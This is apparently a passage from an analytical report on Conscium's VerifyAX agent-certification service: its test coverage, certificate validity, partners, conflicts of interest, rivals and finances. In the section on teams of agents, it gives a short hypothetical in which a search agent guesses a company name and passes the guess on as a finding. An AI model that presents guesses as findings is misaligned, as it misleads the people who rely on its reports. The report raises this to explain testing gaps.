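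VerifyAX's simulated characters resemble the personas, the method that covered the fewest requirements. But its knowledge tests start from the customer's documents, which makes them more like the tests based on extracts. The pilot cannot show where VerifyAX would rank. It suggests that a buyer should ask for a list of the agent's requirements and the tests that cover each one, because many lively conversations can still leave important rules untested.

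### One agent or a team?

Startups Magazine reported at the launch that VerifyAX would certify agents as "fit for purpose". A team of agents can still fail even if each agent in it is fit for purpose.

Suppose the analyst's agent gets its information from a second agent that searches the ship reports. The search agent guesses that Northgate Engineering bought the cargo and passes on the name as a finding. The analyst's agent follows its rule to use only the material it receives and puts the false name in the briefing. A test of the analyst's agent with genuine reports would not have revealed this problem.

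Engineers sometimes certify a system in parts by showing that each part works if the others meet certain conditions. Tuan and Sanyal point out that this assumes a part always responds to the same message in the same way, which an agent based on a language model may not do. They leave the problem for future work.

Conscium could test the whole team. According to its slides, a simulation can include more than one customer agent, and the available tests include coordination between agents. The certificate would then need to list the team's members and describe how they work together, and replacing one of them would require another test.

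### Who stands behind the certificate, and when does it lapse?

AIUC-1, another certification scheme for AI agents, combines a structured audit with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make an agent misbehave. BSI, a British standards and certification body, audits the company's governance, policies, processes and controls, according to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI's own description of the service it sells.

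| | VerifyAX certificate | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirements? | Whoever defines the agent's role | AIUC, through its scheme |
| Who does the assessment? | Conscium, using its own platform | BSI does the controls audit; no name found for the adversarial tester |
| Who checks the assessor? | No outside body found | Three accreditation bodies oversee BSI's work on a related AI standard; none found for AIUC-1 itself |
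| When does the certificate lapse? | No rule found | No rule found |

A shared scheme makes it easier to compare suppliers, but a buyer can learn more about a particular job from requirements written for that role. The audit can also cover things that a simulated conversation would miss, such as who is allowed to change the agent's instructions. Good policies don't show that an agent follows them, so a buyer might want both an audit and simulated tests.

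The related standard in the table, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how organisations manage AI. BSI's accreditation for it gives some assurance about BSI as an auditor but does not show that AIUC-1's adversarial tests catch dangerous agents. Conscium's certificate has a more basic problem, because no outside body appears to check either the tester or the test.

The date on a certificate matters because agents change. Gouy, writing for the software company ServiceNow, warns that models behave differently from one version to the next and that even small edits to an agent's instructions can greatly change its results. A customer may therefore learn little from a March certificate about the agent they are using in June, even if the agent's name and job are the same.

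Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that would identify the agent's code, its model and the version of the ontology behind the tests. A change to any of these would make the certificate invalid, and it would also expire after a set time. They did not test this rule, and it could be expensive for a company that updates its agents every week. A buyer could still put a similar rule in the contract, requiring the supplier to announce every change of model or instructions and to repeat the relevant tests before the new version starts work.

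## Who uses VerifyAX, and does it pay for the consciousness research?

Three organisations have publicly backed VerifyAX: the advertising group WPP, the IT company Exponential-e and the government fund NSSIF. Searches found no figures for what any of them has paid, how many agents they have tested or how those agents scored. Searches also found no named paying customer and no evidence that sales of VerifyAX fund Conscium's research on consciousness.

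These relationships differ as evidence of demand. A partner agrees to work with a company but may never pay it. A reseller sells the company's product to its own customers, usually for a share of the price. A pilot is a limited trial, which may be free. A paying customer is the best evidence of demand, especially one that renews its contract.

### WPP

WPP is both a partner and an owner. Conscium says in its slides that WPP provides access to clients and sales channels, as well as managers and expertise. Conscium also describes WPP in the slides as a source of test scenarios, starting with marketing and communications.

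When VerifyAX launched in 2025, WPP's chief technology officer, Stephan Pretorius, said the partnership would let WPP "rigorously test and validate the performance of our agents", Startups Magazine reported. WPP built its roughly 30,000 agents for WPP Open, its marketing platform.

WPP would be an important customer even at a low price. If it paid £10 to test each of those agents once, Conscium would earn about £300,000, which is more than it had in the bank at the end of 2024. But WPP might get the tests free or at a discount in return for investing in Conscium and helping to develop the product.

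WPP's exact stake is unclear. In early 2024, Companies House's *Company Overview for CONSCIUM LTD (15404582)* listed Hulme as the only person with significant control, with more than 50% but less than 75% of the votes. WPP Group (UK) Ltd joined him on that list in April 2024, according to Endole's company data page, *Conscium Ltd*. Companexia's data page, *CONSCIUM LTD*, gives WPP 50–75% of the shares and lists two ranges for Hulme, 25–50% and 50–75%. They cannot both own more than half, so Hulme's higher range may date from before WPP joined. Conscium has issued more shares since then, which could have changed both stakes.

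The two companies are also connected by an address in London. Conscium's registered office is at Sea Containers House, and Companies House's *Company Overview for WPP GROUP (UK) LTD (02670617)* gives the same address for the company that controls WPP Group (UK).

### Exponential-e

Exponential-e and Conscium announced their partnership on 6 March 2026. Conscium provides the testing platform, and Exponential-e provides secure IT infrastructure and access to its customers. They are targeting public bodies and private companies, including those in highly regulated industries. Exponential-e stresses "sovereign" technology, which usually means that data and systems stay under national control. That could matter to a government department that cannot send its records abroad.

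The announcement is about future sales. Exponential-e's chief innovation officer, Jonathan Bridges, said the company intended to expand its ability to support customers who deploy agents. The announcement doesn't name a customer, price or sales target, or specify whether Exponential-e will resell VerifyAX, include it in a wider service or use it to test its own agents. Exponential-e may become a reseller, but the evidence so far only supports calling it a "partner".

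### The NSSIF pilot

Computing & Business reported on 2 December 2026 that NSSIF is supporting the pilot through a programme to explore how government departments could assess AI agents for specific jobs. One potential use is faster intelligence analysis. Conscium provides VerifyAX for the pilot. Computing & Business did not name a department or say how many agents will take part.

NSSIF, a venture fund, appears to be supporting a trial with Conscium rather than investing in the company, although a private investment remains possible. The coverage of the pilot mentions no funding round, sum or stake. By comparison, *Refute raises £5 million seed round to advance AI‑powered counter‑disinformation capabilities*, NSSIF's announcement of an investment in another company, gives the amount raised, names the lead investor and lists NSSIF among the other participants.

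Its support may include a fee, which would give Conscium some income from the pilot. But a government fund pays for a trial to find out whether the product is useful, so a department buying VerifyAX after seeing the results would be stronger evidence of demand.

### Can Conscium be an independent tester?

Hulme has had roles at both of Conscium's commercial partners while running Conscium. He was already advising Exponential-e when it announced the partnership. SXSW London's undated page *Daniel Hulme* lists him as WPP's chief AI officer, but the latest dated confirmation found was his January 2026 interview with AI Magazine.

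The obvious worry is that Conscium will be lenient. Suppose WPP wants a certificate for an agent that writes advertisements, and the agent scores 88% when the pass mark is 90%. Conscium could lower the pass mark or drop a scenario that the agent found difficult. It would have a reason to, because WPP is a shareholder and could send it more customers. Hulme would also be judging the work of a company whose AI he was responsible for until at least January. This could happen without anyone acting dishonestly, because there is often a respectable argument for calling a difficult scenario unrealistic.

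But start-ups often find their first customers through their founders and investors, and Conscium needed real agents to develop its tests on. WPP also has reason to want strict tests, because a faulty agent could embarrass it in front of a client.

That second reply depends on who will use the result. A lenient test harms WPP if it wants to find faults before its own staff use an agent. But if WPP wants to show a certificate to a client, a lenient test could help it win the contract while the client bears the risk, so the same test could be much less trustworthy as a sales document than as an internal check.

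Reviewers can also read the transcripts and challenge a generous score. This safeguard would not reveal a difficult question that Conscium had left out of the test. WPP's clients might not see the transcripts, but a client could reasonably ask for them, along with the requirements, the pass mark and the date Conscium set it.

Conscium's independence also depends on whose agent it tests. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Geordie, a start-up that monitors companies' AI agents, tells customers they need a view of their agents that does not come from the vendors. By that standard, Conscium is independent when it has no ties to the agent's supplier. It is not independent of WPP, and an agent supplied by Exponential-e would raise a milder version of the same problem.

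### Trials, demonstrations and prices

Conscium's website offers a free trial, a user guide and demonstrations on request. A small developer could probably start without help, while a bank or government department would probably want a demonstration and a contract. Searches found no prices or details of what each price tier includes.

The Agentic Governance Assessment could lead to sales, because a company that discovers it has no list of its agents, or no rule for approving them, may then want to buy tests. No price for the assessment has turned up, nor has a count of the companies that have taken it.

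How Conscium charges could affect how well its customers test. If it charges for each conversation, a customer has a reason to stop after 20, even though 300 without a failure would be much more informative. A fixed subscription would encourage customers to repeat tests after every update, but Conscium would then pay to run the AI models that play the characters and score the replies. Buyers should compare the price of a useful number of tests, including repeats, and not just the starting price.

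### Competitors

Approve, made by the Edinburgh company Aveni, is a close British rival to VerifyAX. According to Aveni's *Find the gaps in your AI agent before your customers do*, Approve puts a financial firm's agent through conversations with more than 600 simulated customers, from confident investors to people making a difficult financial decision under stress. It scores each conversation using Aveni's list of risks, which draws on the rules of the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). When it flags a problem, it links to the relevant rule.

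Aveni says it is building Approve with a founding group of UK financial firms that includes major banks. It does not name them on that page, so its customers are no easier to check than Conscium's. Aveni has more funding than Conscium, at least on public figures. It raised £11 million in 2024, according to Edinburgh Innovations, the University of Edinburgh's commercialisation service, which helped start the company.

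Google has built similar tests into its platform for building agents. Google Cloud's *Evaluate agents built with Managed Agents API on Agent Platform* describes software that reads an agent's instructions and list of tools, then generates conversations to test it. A simulated user talks to the agent, and the software records the agent's replies, tool calls and intermediate steps, then scores the recording. Developers can also score the agent's past conversations with real users.

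| | VerifyAX | Approve | Google's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended customers | Companies and public bodies | UK financial firms | Developers on Google's platform |
| Basis for the tests | The agent's role | Simulated financial customers and risk categories | The agent's instructions and tools |
| Basis for the score | Requirements set for the role | Aveni's list of risks, based on FCA rules | Ready-made measures such as safety and task success |
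| Record of tool calls | Unclear from public descriptions | No details found | Yes |

The record of tool calls gives Google an advantage over any tester that sees only the conversation. But tests based on an agent's instructions can repeat the mistakes in those instructions. If a shop limits refunds to £100 but the developer forgot to tell the agent, automatically generated tests may never check the limit. A tester that worked from the shop's written policy would be more likely to find the problem. Developers can ask Google's software for particular kinds of scenario, such as refund requests, but they have to think of those scenarios themselves.

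An outside tester also has the advantage of not selling the platform. Google benefits commercially if agents on its platform appear to work well, so a sceptical buyer or regulator will trust its tests less. An outside tester could also run the same tests on agents from several platforms, which would help a company choose between them. Conscium can offer both advantages, but so can Aveni in finance, and Conscium would need to disclose its ties to WPP whenever they were relevant.

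### What the company accounts show

Conscium's 2024 accounts cover its first year, before VerifyAX launched. At the end of that year it had about £182,000 in the bank and net assets of about £396,000, according to Endole. It had five employees. If each had cost £60,000 a year, the cash would have lasted about seven months.

More than half of the net assets were not cash, so Conscium could not use them to pay salaries. Companexia lists £211,210 of intangible assets, a category that includes software and intellectual property. These could be valuable, and Conscium may have counted the cost of developing its own software among them, but the published figures do not identify them.

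The money probably came from shareholders. Conscium owed only about £22,000, so it had not borrowed much, and it had not yet launched a commercial product. WPP is the only outside investor named in public sources. No public record of a grant to Conscium has turned up.

Conscium then issued new shares on four dates between 1 July 2025 and 5 January 2026. In August 2025 it filed new articles of association, the company's internal rules, which companies often change when they take on new investment. Endole counted six shareholders in February 2026 but did not name them. That number would fit the five founders and WPP.

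These filings do not show how much Conscium raised. Companexia lists share capital of £17 to £52 for the four dates, but those figures are the face value of the shares, and investors can pay far more than that. At the end of 2024, the face value was apparently £2, while the company had net assets of almost £400,000.

The accounts for 2025, the year of the launch, were due by 30 September 2026, but no copy has been found. They may not show sales, because UK rules have allowed small companies to leave their profit and loss account out of the public filing, and Endole lists turnover for 2024 as "unreported". Endole also places Conscium in a size category for companies with turnover under £1 million, but this is not evidence that it had any sales.

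### Does VerifyAX pay for the research?

VerifyAX's revenue can help fund consciousness research only if it exceeds the product's costs and Conscium spends the surplus on that research. For example, if VerifyAX brought in £400,000 a year and cost £350,000 to run, improve and sell, Conscium would have £50,000 left for other work. If its consciousness research cost £200,000 a year, shareholders or donors would have to provide the remaining £150,000. If VerifyAX cost £500,000 a year instead, it would lose £100,000 that could have gone to research.

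Public sources document no sales of VerifyAX and give none of the actual financial figures. The product may well earn revenue, since Conscium has a pricing page and three organisations have shown interest, but the pricing page is evidence only that Conscium wants to sell it.

There is even less evidence that the revenue covers Conscium's costs. The share issues suggest that the company needed outside money in the months after the launch, as most young software companies do. They don't prove that it was losing money, because a profitable company may also issue shares to grow faster or reward staff.

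The only support for the claim that sales fund consciousness research is Conscium's plan for a profitable business, and in its slides Conscium does not promise the research a share of the profits. Any profit could also go to the neuromorphic team, to further work on VerifyAX or to shareholders.

VerifyAX did not fund the start of the research. By the time of the slides, Conscium had written two white papers on consciousness and recruited its scientific advisers, but the verification platform was still under development. Shareholders probably paid for most of that early work.

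Some of the research may also cost Conscium very little. The slides describe Solms and his lab as the core of Conscium's own consciousness lab, so the University of Cape Town or outside funders may pay for part of the work. Besides investing in Conscium, WPP may have supported it by paying the salaries of the founders who worked at WPP. Neither arrangement is documented in enough detail to estimate the amount.

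### How the business could help or distort the research

A profitable VerifyAX would give Conscium income that did not depend on grants or on investors' interest in consciousness. The researchers could also use the testing platform to place an artificial agent in a simulated world, remove something it needed and watch how it responded. This would suit Solms's work on agents that try to keep themselves going.

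The most likely harm to the research is neglect. If a large customer wants a new feature by Friday, a small company will probably assign its engineers to that and postpone the consciousness experiment. This can happen repeatedly without anyone deciding against the research.

Conscium also has a commercial reason to sound confident about testing for consciousness, which it has listed as the highest level of verification. A finding that behaviour cannot reveal consciousness would be scientifically valuable but would make that level much harder to sell. Exaggerating the prospects of such a test would break Conscium's own principle against overconfident claims.

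Customers could create the opposite pressure. A company with 30,000 agents might not welcome evidence that some of them could suffer, because it might then have to change or switch off systems it relies on. WPP would have this interest both as a user of agents and as a Conscium shareholder. No evidence has been found that WPP has tried to influence the research, and today's agents may give it no reason to worry.

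Conscium has shown some willingness to publish views that do not suit its business. The book edited by Chace and Lappas includes scepticism about conscious AI, and several of the company's advisers disagree in public. But publishing a sceptical essay does the business little harm. It would be harder for Conscium to publish a study by its own team that undermined a product it was about to sell.

Funding outside researchers could reduce these pressures, but only if they can publish without Conscium's approval. Conscium has funded the non-profit PRISM, but PRISM's *Dr. Daniel Hulme* lists Hulme as a founding partner, so PRISM is not fully separate from Conscium either. Conscium could give researchers a fixed budget for several years and agree in writing to let them publish results that are bad for sales.
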